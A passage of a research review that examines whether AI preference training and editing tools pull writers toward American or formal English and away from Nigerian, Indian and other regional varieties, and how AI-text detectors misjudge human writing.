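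$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

It is 0 for texts with identical shares and 1 for texts with no bigrams in common. "It is not" and "It is fine" share one of their two bigrams. Both sums are then 0.5, and the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. The actual distances are of about this size:

| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to American English | American minus Nigerian |
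|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, assistant | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, assistant | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

A higher value in the last column means that a model is relatively closer to Nigerian English. Both base models start at 0.0149. Post-training raised the figure by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. The gap between these two changes, called a difference in differences, is 0.0049, in the direction the hypothesis predicts. This method cancels out anything that affects a model equally before and after post-training.

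The distances show that Llama 2 moved away from both Nigerian and American English, though more from American English, whereas Chooi describes it as moving towards Nigerian English. Chooi reports no margin of error for any of these figures, so it is hard to know whether 0.0049 is more than noise.

To find which phrases were responsible, Chooi scored each bigram by multiplying how much more common it is in the Nigerian texts than in the American ones by how much more post-training had raised its frequency in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. The ten bigrams that most strongly linked Llama 2 with Nigerian English include "it is" and "is not" but no contractions. The ten that most strongly linked Llama 3.1 with American English include "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects this difference with Nigerian schooling, where formal English is a mark of education.

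Nigerian writers do use contractions, however. In a survey Chooi cites, 87 per cent of students at a Nigerian college said they used them. Post-training may also make any model more formal. Chooi replies that Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions, but the scores show only that the two models changed differently. Both could have become more formal, with Llama 2 changing more.

The test may simply have measured how much each model's writing resembles an essay. The remaining bigrams on the Nigerian list include "of the", "by the" and "such as", which are common in reports and essays from any country. Those on the American list include "I was", "do you" and "and then", which are common in stories and conversation. Chooi removed speech and television scripts from the American sample, but it still contains fiction. Chooi names this difference in genre as a key limitation.

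The counts for "delve" are tiny, and Chooi draws no conclusion from them. Bigrams containing it occur 5 times in the Nigerian texts and 22 times in the much larger American sample, so the Nigerian rate is about four times as high. Since each use of a word normally falls in two bigrams, those five may represent only two or three uses. Post-training raised the count from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1, so the latter, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, ended up using the word more.

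The annotators' role is itself presumed. Chooi thinks Meta very likely used Scale AI, in which it later bought a 49 per cent stake, but offers no record of Nigerians working on Llama 2. The shutdown doesn't prove that Llama 3.1 was free of their influence either, since Meta could have reused older data. Meta also had a year to change its example answers, guidelines and methods, any of which could alter the style. The comparison can't separate these causes because it covers only one pair of models.

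Chooi proposes a better test comparing Kenya and the Philippines. The shutdown affected Kenyan annotators but not Filipino ones, so if annotators pass on their English, the same shift should appear for Kenyan English but not for Philippine English.

### The English that schools reward

The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' offers a different account of why chatbot prose and African prose sound alike to some people. *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me* (Olang', 2025) begins with a client who asked him to rewrite a proposal with "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT.

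Olang' traces his style to the composition paper in the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, an exam that decided which secondary school a child could attend. Pupils had forty minutes and learned to open with a proverb, build each paragraph on a topic sentence and return to the proverb at the end. They kept lists of "wow words" and wrote that characters "strode purposefully" rather than "walked". Teachers read the best essays aloud as models. Olang' says this style descends from the Queen's English of colonial officials and missionaries, which became a sign of education and class after independence.

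This is one writer's recollection, but it matters for the argument about annotators because the resemblance could have arisen without them. Kenyan students and language models both learned from large amounts of formal, edited English, so each could have picked up balanced sentences and "furthermore" independently.

If annotators did have an influence, the essay suggests that they may have passed on the English that earned them marks at school. Comparing two answers for pay is much like marking a composition. An annotator in Nairobi may speak and text quite differently and still choose the answer with the grander vocabulary, because a teacher would have rewarded it. Someone in Delhi may write "do the needful" every day and still consider "complete the task" better English. One of the teachers in Hamid and colleagues' study drew the same distinction about "a research".

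Annotators whose work depends on agreeing with the client's researchers, or with colleagues in dozens of other countries, also have good reason to guess what those people would choose. The safest guess is a widely taught standard. An annotator who defends a local phrase risks looking careless, and under a procedure like NVIDIA's the rating may be discarded anyway.

Spelling is a rough test of how much annotators' schooling influences assistants. Schools in Kenya, Nigeria and India teach "colour", so if annotators from those countries had determined how assistants spell, assistants should favour British spelling. In Nayeem and Rafiei's tests, the assistants favoured American spelling. But annotators can't choose "colour" when both answers say "color", and they may have been told in their guidelines to ignore spelling.

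Hiring more annotators in Lagos or Mumbai therefore would not necessarily protect Nigerian or Indian English. It would probably help with local names and facts, and with phrases that educated people there are willing to defend in writing. But if the guidelines ask only which answer is better written, many of the new annotators may judge by the standards they learned at school.

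## How much of the pull comes from preference training?

Preference training adjusts base models that have already learned from text with about three American spellings for every British one. A model may therefore favour "color" before annotators rate any of its answers, so an American default in the finished assistant doesn't show that preference training caused it.

To measure the effect of preference training, researchers have to test the same model as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. Nayeem and Rafiei found that Llama's assistant version leaned more towards American spelling than its base model, but they didn't test the version after supervised fine-tuning alone. The full comparison needs a developer who has released all three versions, which rules out the leading commercial assistants. Base models also don't reliably follow instructions, which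 weakens the comparison.

A stricter design starts from a model with no initial bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes an experiment using simulated annotators with planted biases. Before training, the model signed its answers equally often with names from each group, so any imbalance afterwards must have come from preference training. The same design would work for "kindly" and "please", but the studies of real varieties have all had to start from models that were already biased.

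### Guessing words from three kinds of English

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared the stages using transcripts of a word game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player hinted at a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tried to guess it. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked a model to guess the word.

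The base models were very bad at this. Llama 2 7B got about 5 per cent of the words right and Mistral 7B about 8 per cent, with almost no difference between the three varieties. Supervised fine-tuning improved Mistral's results on all three, but by different amounts. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for two assistants that different developers fine-tuned from Mistral.

| Variety | Mistral SFT | OpenChat 3.5 |
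|---|---|---|
| American English | 29.3 | 36.3 |
| Nigerian English | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| Indian English | 15.2 | 20.3 |

Across the models tested, the accuracy gap between varieties of English grew from about 1 point before this training to as much as 17.1 points after all its stages. The preference training stage changed little. Zephyr, which is Mistral SFT after DPO, improved significantly on the American dialogues. Starling, which is OpenChat after reinforcement learning from GPT-4's judgments, showed no significant change, although its accuracy fell most on the Nigerian dialogues.

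Most of the gap therefore appeared with supervised fine-tuning, but the model may have learned it earlier, from its original training text. A base model that gets 8 per cent of the words is failing at the game in every variety, probably because it hasn't been trained to respond with a guess. This floor effect would hide any difference in how well it handles each variety. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer, so the difference could then appear for the first time. Yang's evidence in *The Dialect Tax* that base models predict African American English less accurately makes this explanation more plausible. The groups also gave their own hints, so some of the gap may come from what the players talked about.

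The game measures understanding rather than editing, and a model could understand "do the needful" perfectly and still delete it. These models also date from 2023, so the results may not apply to current ones.

### British spelling, stage by stage

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, a much larger comparison published in October 2026, Kou, Li and colleagues followed ten open models through every released stage of training. They wrote 287 requests, such as one for advice about theatre tickets, each in Standard American English and several other varieties. They then checked whether the replies followed the user's variety, ignoring any phrases copied from the request.

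Their spelling score takes the number of British spellings per 100 words in replies to British requests, subtracts the number in replies to American requests, and divides the result by the same difference between the requests. A score of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that they don't differ. A reply containing few words that the two countries spell differently can score below 1 even if it spells them all the British way.

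The table gives the scores for six of the models. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Share of the fall due to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 | 18% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 55% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 34% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 33% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 73% |
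| Zephyr 7B | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.066 | 46% |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both made the models less responsive to British spelling, and neither is consistently the bigger cause. Each stage's share of the fall is a rough estimate, especially for OLMo 3, whose total fall is small. The shares also depend on how the researchers prompted the base model. The OLMo 2 7B base model scored 0.171 when it completed a transcript of a conversation with an assistant, but 0.136 when it continued the user's text. If the lower figure is the starting point, DPO accounts for about 80 per cent of the fall. The comparison of scores after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO is more reliable, because both versions used the same chat format, and DPO lowered the score in nine of the ten models. A further stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers, left OLMo 2 7B's score almost unchanged at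 0.060.

Preference training had a clearer effect on register. DPO made all ten models less responsive to casual writing. In OLMo 2 7B, the score for informal requests fell from 0.039 to 0.009, while formal requests still scored 0.141 afterwards. A model that becomes more formal for formal users but no longer becomes less formal for casual ones will write fairly formally for everybody, which fits the house style better than Americanisation.

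For African American English, preference training had little left to remove. The base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.150 when given real tweets in the chat format. Supervised fine-tuning cut the score to 0.008, and it was 0.009 after DPO. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports something similar about attitudes. Llama 3 and Mistral began with very different covert biases about speakers of African American English, and training on preference data changed those biases relatively little.

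Kou and colleagues also looked for a bias in the training itself. They took two versions of the same reply, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and measured how much each training stage changed the probability of each. After adjusting for length and each version's initial probability, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten models. But the preregistered analysis was statistically clear in only two models, and supervised fine-tuning showed the same contrast. British and Australian English also differed from the standard only in spelling, whereas the other two differed in grammar or vocabulary, so the contrast may have nothing to do with prestige.

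The study shows that a finished assistant can still use British spelling, though it tested replies rather than edits and didn't include Indian English. Five deployed chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 0.089 and 0.207, about the same range as the open base models. The chatbots' developers haven't released versions from earlier stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether training preserved the British spelling or restored it.

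### How a slight preference becomes a habit

If RLHF fully maximises its objective, a reward gap of Δ between two phrasings multiplies the odds of the favoured one by e^(Δ/β).

Suppose a model can write only "please" or "kindly" at one point in an email. Let p₀ be its probability of writing "please" before training and p the probability afterwards, and let Δ be the reward gap in favour of "please". Leaving out a constant, the average that training tries to raise is

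$$J(p) = p\,\Delta - \beta\left[p \log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The first term grows as the model writes "please" more often. The bracket, the Kullback-Leibler divergence or KL, measures the drift from the starting model: it is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as they separate. J is largest where its slope is zero:

$$\Delta - \beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right] = 0$$

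Rearranging gives the odds of "please" after training:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If 62 per cent of judges prefer "please", the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The table shows how often the trained model would write "please" for two starting points.

| β | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 29% |
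| 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 97% |

If the model starts with even odds and β is 1, it reproduces the judges' split exactly. With a smaller β it exaggerates the split, and at 0.1 even a model that strongly favoured "kindly" at the start almost stops using it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. The loss of "kindly" would then be the correct solution to the problem the developers set, rather than a fault in the algorithm.

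The formula also explains how an American default can survive preference training that is neutral about spelling. If two spellings earn the same reward, Δ is zero and their relative odds don't change, whatever the value of β. If annotators ignore spelling, the base model's lean towards "color" remains.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The calculation assumes a single reward for everyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argue that because users differ, these methods may not satisfy people even on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply, traces the worst failures to a mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the starting model would write. This could happen in editing if, for example, the starting model sometimes writes "kindly" but the judges compared drafts by a model that never does.

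In practice, training also stops before reaching the maximum, and a model can't adjust one word independently of everything else it has learned, so the shift may be much smaller. But it can be larger too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't reach the ideal solution, a small β can drive it to concentrate on even fewer outputs.

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but it can overshoot for another reason. Its loss on each judgment keeps falling as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. If the data record many judgments of the same pair, the choices of the 38 per cent who preferred "kindly" limit how far the model goes, but if each pair appears only once, with one winner, nothing in that pair limits it.

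Finally, the training prompts may never involve a choice between varieties of English. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling's reward model on 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a 0.93 correlation with Americans' opinions of them in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet the assistant trained with that reward model ranked countries much as the other Mistral models did. The researchers infer that a reward model has little influence on subjects missing from the training prompts.

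Regional English is also nearly absent from the preference data. Kou and colleagues' software flagged African American or Singaporean grammar in only 0.81 per cent of the prompts in OLMo 2 7B's preference data and 0.64 per cent of those in Tülu 3's. These shares may be too high, since experts confirmed only three of the 18 flagged messages they checked from a separate set of chat logs. The judges will rarely have seen a draft from Chennai, but preference training could still affect "kindly" through ordinary requests for polite emails.

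### A preference for familiar text

Judges might favour American phrasing simply because they like text that sounds familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference for familiar text typicality bias. They trace it to well-known findings in psychology, including that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text to be more truthful when it is easy to read.

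To measure it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection in which people rated answers to the same prompts. The two answers in each pair had equal ratings for correctness. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π₀(y) is its probability under a base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. So raters found the more predictable answer more helpful, even when both were equally correct. Some of this may be good judgment, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

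With this reward, the optimal odds between two equally useful phrasings are the starting odds raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and starting odds of three to one in favour of "color" would become more than 1,500 to one.

That greatly overstates the effect on a single word. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In a 200-token email, changing one word moves the average only a two-hundredth as much as it moves the total, so the odds would rise from 3 to about 3.1. But if the tokens of one whole draft are on average 1.65 times as probable as those of a rival draft, the same bias multiplies its odds by about 17. Typicality bias therefore explains a uniform house style better than it explains American spelling.

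AI judges seem to share the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did. The study then tested whether training strengthens this preference. Models from each training stage of OLMo 2 7B and Zephyr wrote short stories and chose the better story in pairs written by the other family. Training barely shifted their choices towards the more predictable story. The data allow for a shift of at most about 5 percentage points, even for the stories that differed most. The evidence is limited to ten story prompts and two small models, but it suggests that much of an AI judge's preference for predictable text predates its training as an assistant.

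The stories became more predictable, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. Scored by the other family's base model, OLMo's stories were 9.2 per cent less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning than before it, and 7.0 per cent less after DPO. For Zephyr the figures were 24.9 and 24.0 per cent.

### Which stage makes answers alike

Some studies attribute the loss of variety in a model's answers to supervised fine-tuning, and others to DPO. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, offer a reason for the disagreement. They followed two assistants built from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, Olmo 3, with the same sequence of methods but different data. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

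| | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 38% |
| Lost in DPO | 4% | 23% |
| Change in reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

All the figures are percentages of the base model's diversity. Think was fine-tuned on example answers from only two other models, and had little variety left for DPO to remove. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and DPO removed much more of its variety. The two models aren't fully independent, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned version of Think, but the comparison shows that the loss of diversity can't be blamed on the same method in every model.

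The measure also concerns variety in meaning, and the models' wording often stayed as varied as before or became more varied. An editor has to keep the meaning and choose the wording, so these percentages don't apply to editing emails. The effect probably still depends on the data, so if the example edits always replace "kindly" with "please", preference training would have almost nothing left to remove.

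## What happens to people who write with these tools?

Most experiments on AI editing give a model a finished text and compare the original with the edited version. In everyday use, a person sees the model's suggestions and can refuse them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, observed people making that choice. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and kept only those who had always lived in the country where they were born.

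Each participant wrote four pieces of at least 50 words in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. When one of these writers paused, up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, and pressing Tab accepted them. The other 53 participants wrote without suggestions.

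The experiment tested autocomplete, which suggests words before the writer has chosen any. It therefore can't show whether people would let a model edit words they have already chosen, for example by deleting "kindly" from a finished email.

### Who saved time?

The Indians relied on the suggestions more than the Americans did. On average, AI text made up 53 per cent of the Indians' writing, compared with 42 per cent for the Americans, and the Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions in a task, compared with 19 per cent for the Americans.

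Both groups finished sooner with suggestions. The Indians averaged 180 seconds per task with suggestions and 278 without, a saving of 35 per cent. The Americans averaged 161 seconds with suggestions and 232 without, a saving of 30 per cent. The Indians saved 28 seconds more than the Americans, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 85 seconds more to 30 seconds less, so there is no clear difference in time saved.

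Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Americans benefited more. Their measure is productivity per suggestion, which is a writer's speed in words per second divided by the number of suggestions the writer accepted. But that speed includes the writer's own typing. If two people each write 60 words in 180 seconds, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts five, they score 0.11 and 0.07. Because the Indians accepted more suggestions, they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion had helped them just as much.

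The researchers also argue that the suggestions suited the Indians less well, because the Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent for the Americans. They tested the difference by drawing 100 random resamples of the tasks and running a t-test that treated them as 100 independent observations. This gave a p-value below 0.001, but they could have made it as small as they liked by drawing more resamples. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a difference of about 4 points, with a standard error of about 6 and a p-value of about 0.5. Even a real difference might not mean the suggestions suited the Indians less well, because people who accept more suggestions also have more chances to modify one.

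### Did the Indians write more like the Americans?

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether suggestions made the writing more alike by turning each piece into an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair on the same task. The average similarity between Indians' and Americans' writing was 0.48 when both groups wrote without suggestions and 0.54 when both had them. The table gives the increases as effect sizes (d), meaning here the rise divided by the spread of the similarity scores.

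| Pieces compared | Increase in similarity (d) |
|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians | 0.26 |
| Americans with other Americans | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans, both using AI | 0.44 |
| Indians using AI with Americans writing alone | 0.22 |
| Americans using AI with Indians writing alone | 0.12 |

The last two rows are the evidence that the Indians moved towards the Americans more than the Americans moved towards them. But the researchers didn't test the difference between these rows. Their other tests treat the pairs as independent, although the 2,784 pairs of Indian and American pieces written without AI came from only 53 people. Each piece appears in at least 24 pairs, so one unusual essay lowers all of those pairs' scores. The p-values are therefore much too small, and the gap between 0.22 and 0.12 could be chance.

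Embeddings also mix topic with style. If more people write about pizza, their essays score as more similar even if their English doesn't change. The email task largely avoids this problem because everyone asked for the same thing.

In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from the embeddings whether an Indian or an American had written each piece. Across all four tasks, its accuracy was 90.6 per cent without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 per cent of the assisted emails, so the classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart in those emails.

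This is the best evidence in the experiment that suggestions affect style as well as subject matter. It doesn't show that the shared style was American, because people who take half their words from the same source will sound alike whatever variety of English that source uses. One of the most common suggestions for the email was "finds you well", a stock courtesy that is at least as consistent with a house style as with American English. The researchers don't report what happened to openings such as "Respected sir".

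Vocabulary variety shows more clearly which group changed. Without AI, the Indian writers used a smaller share of distinct words than the Americans. With AI, their share rose to the American level, while the Americans' share stayed about the same. This fits Americanisation, but a model that pulls everyone towards one level would have the same effect if the Americans were already near it. Grammar correction probably doesn't explain the change, since a grammar checker did not find a larger drop in errors among the Indian writers than among the Americans.

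### Diwali, biryani and Shah Rukh Khan

GPT-4o's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food. Few of the Indian participants followed these suggestions. Of the 36 who wrote with suggestions, five chose Christmas and three chose sushi. Of the 24 who wrote alone, three chose Christmas and none chose sushi.

For public figures, Agarwal and colleagues report that 54 per cent of the Indians writing alone chose an Indian, compared with 44 per cent (16 of 36) of those with suggestions. But their full list of choices shows that 23 of the 36, or 64 per cent, chose an Indian. The researchers seem to have counted names instead of people, since the list has 16 different Indian names, but five people chose Shah Rukh Khan and four chose the former president APJ Abdul Kalam. With the corrected figure, Indians with suggestions chose an Indian more often than those writing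 alone, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

The suggestions may have had more effect on how people described their choices. One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without suggestions, mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, honouring cows and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". On biryani, a participant without suggestions described the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers describe this as a Western view of Indian culture, but it also resembles the generic language of restaurant menus.

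These examples come from different people, and the researchers selected them by hand. They report that the assisted essays lacked details such as bursting firecrackers, but their own assisted Diwali example contains the phrase "burst fireworks". An assisted essay on Ugadi, the Telugu new year, describes the morning bath, the prayers and offering a special dish to the gods.

### From the screen into speech

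People can also pick up a model's words and use them later without its help. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched podcasts, where speakers can't paste in ChatGPT's text, for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The July 2026 version of the study covers 824,634 episodes that software classed as unscripted conversation.

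The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They used a weighted average of the frequencies of other words, for which ChatGPT has no strong preference, that had closely followed the frequency of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44 per cent more frequent than predicted between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30 per cent in business and education podcasts, and 9 per cent in a general sample. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common.

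By April 2026, the end of the period, "delve" had fallen below its predicted frequency in all the groups where it had risen, probably because people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Newer GPT models also use it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more frequent, but the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

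In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues found a similar rise in such words in talks at machine-learning conferences. Many speakers prepare those talks in writing, so the podcasts are better evidence about spontaneous speech.

Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become correspondingly rarer in the podcasts. Speakers of regional English can adopt "meticulous" without giving up "kindly". But Yakura and colleagues sorted the podcasts by subject, not by the speakers' variety of English, so they could have missed a loss confined to Indian or Nigerian speakers.

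In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The synonym each person encountered was chosen at random, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference. The researchers call the result durable, but they tested people in a single session. All the participants were native English speakers, and "mug" and "cup" are both ordinary words. A writer in Chennai might resist replacing "kindly" with "please" because it would also remove some deference. The effect was about as large as those in studies of people talking to each other, so learning a word from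 a machine may be no different from learning one from a person.

### Human writers taken for machines

Some people who write without AI are accused of using it. The client who wanted "a more human touch" from Marcus Olang' implied that he had used it. AI detectors make the same mistake because many of them look for predictable, low-perplexity text, and careful formal writing can be predictable too.

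In 2023 researchers at Stanford tested seven AI-text detectors on essays written for the TOEFL. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated but almost none by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native, so learners could avoid suspicion by using ChatGPT. The TOEFL writers were Chinese students, as *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes, so the study doesn't show how the detectors would treat an educated Nigerian's English.

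More recent work suggests that formality is the greater risk. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) trained an AI-text detector that flagged 70 per cent of formal essays by native speakers at its default setting. At a stricter setting, it flagged 5.5 per cent of them and almost none of the learners' essays or texts in African American English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Correcting the grammar of learners' essays raised their estimated probability of being AI-written by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for essays that were already fluent. A lawyer's letter from Delhi is much closer to the formal essays than to Hinglish, so it may be at risk of being flagged, but Smirnov didn't test one.

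Detectors can also mistake informal regional English for AI writing. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on human writing. Its authors work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. According to the paper's description of its scores, one detector recognised 97 per cent of Standard American English texts as human but only 35 per cent of Singlish texts. Two others also did worse on Singlish, and the fourth labelled nearly everything human. However, the texts were short and casual and came from different collections, so the variety of English may not explain the whole gap.

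Length matters because a short text gives detectors less evidence. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, has said its results differ between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Many work emails are shorter than that.

The choice of detector matters even more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on manuscripts written by non-native writers before 2023, using records from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. The share flagged as AI ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, partly because the researchers applied the same cutoff to every detector. Editing by human professionals lowered the share flagged by some detectors and raised it for others. It fell from 17 to 8 per cent with MAGE, for example, and rose from 25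 to 32 per cent with Fast-DetectGPT.

Leading commercial detectors seem to do better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign of more false alarms for international applicants. However, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of sixteen detectors that found learners' essays were flagged more often. None of these studies gives separate results for formal Indian or Nigerian English.

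Asking an AI to polish your writing can lead detectors to flag it, even if the original would have passed. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the AI detectors GPTZero and Pangram on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After Gemini 3 Flash had polished the abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38 per cent and Pangram 64 per cent. The prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose, so a plain grammar check might cause fewer flags. The detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent of AI-written texts after the researchers ran them through a program designed to disguise them, so an honest writer who asks for a polish may be more likely to be flagged than someone who disguises AI-written work.

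A false accusation of using AI can be hard to answer. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a student who cleared their name by showing the instructor drafts and annotated readings. In 2025, the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI use. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) reports that three of the four involved international or second-language students, and that the reviewers found at least partly against the university in three of the four. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such accusations are.

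Human readers also misjudge texts. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays and guess whether AI had written them. Of the essays the officers suspected, the AI detector GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. The officers rated suspected essays lower than others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and GPTZero's classification. An applicant whose natural style resembles AI writing could therefore receive a lower rating without having used a chatbot.

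### What writers gain

AI suggestions saved the Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment more than a minute and a half per task. The researchers cite earlier work in which suggestions were more useful to non-native speakers, and other studies in which suggestions left writers less satisfied and less likely to feel that the text was their own. The researchers didn't ask their own participants whether the suggestions had made them more confident.

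The admissions essays are better evidence of how AI affects quality. They improved after ChatGPT's release, especially those by international applicants. Grammar, style and clarity improved most, and substance improved less. Isley and colleagues measured quality using a language model's scores, combined to fit admissions officers' ratings. The gains could be valuable to applicants whose weak English had hidden their ideas. But if the model or the officers treated regional phrasing as poor style, removing it would also count as improvement.

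Better essays didn't lead to more offers. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each essay that GPTZero identified as AI-written was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for about 400 other facts about the applicants. With essay quality also held constant, the penalty was 2.6 points, so better writing may have offset about one point of the penalty for sounding like AI. The programme had banned AI, so the penalty might be smaller where employers or journals allow it. Applicants who used AI may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Any such penalty would affect international applicants more often, since 69 per cent of them submitted at least one AI-written essay in 2025, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

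## What should an assistant do with a writer's chosen variety?

A job applicant in Lagos who expects a prejudiced recruiter may want an assistant to remove every trace of Nigerian English from her cover letter. If she asks for that, the assistant should do it. Refusing, or lecturing her about linguistic diversity, would put a principle she may not share ahead of her chances of getting the job. Requests like "improve this email" are harder because they don't mention a variety, so the assistant falls back on a default.

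An assistant could keep the writer's variety unless she asks for a change, edit towards the standard her reader expects, or ask her which she wants.

### The writer's English or the reader's?

The simplest argument for keeping "kindly" is that it isn't an error, so a request to improve an email doesn't obviously cover removing it. Wrongly removing it is also worse than wrongly keeping it, because the writer can see a word she typed and ask for another edit, but people often don't notice when a word is missing.

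But she may not have chosen the word deliberately. Someone who has only ever worked in India may not know that "prepone" puzzles Americans, and leaving it in her email to Chicago doesn't help her. This is a good reason for the assistant to mention the problem, but a weaker reason to change the word, because she can decide for herself once she knows.

One argument for editing towards the reader is that a misunderstood phrase in an email can make it harder for the writer to get an invoice paid or an interview arranged. Some readers, such as recruiters, visa officials and journal editors, also have power over her and may judge her by her English, and she can't change their attitudes before her deadline.

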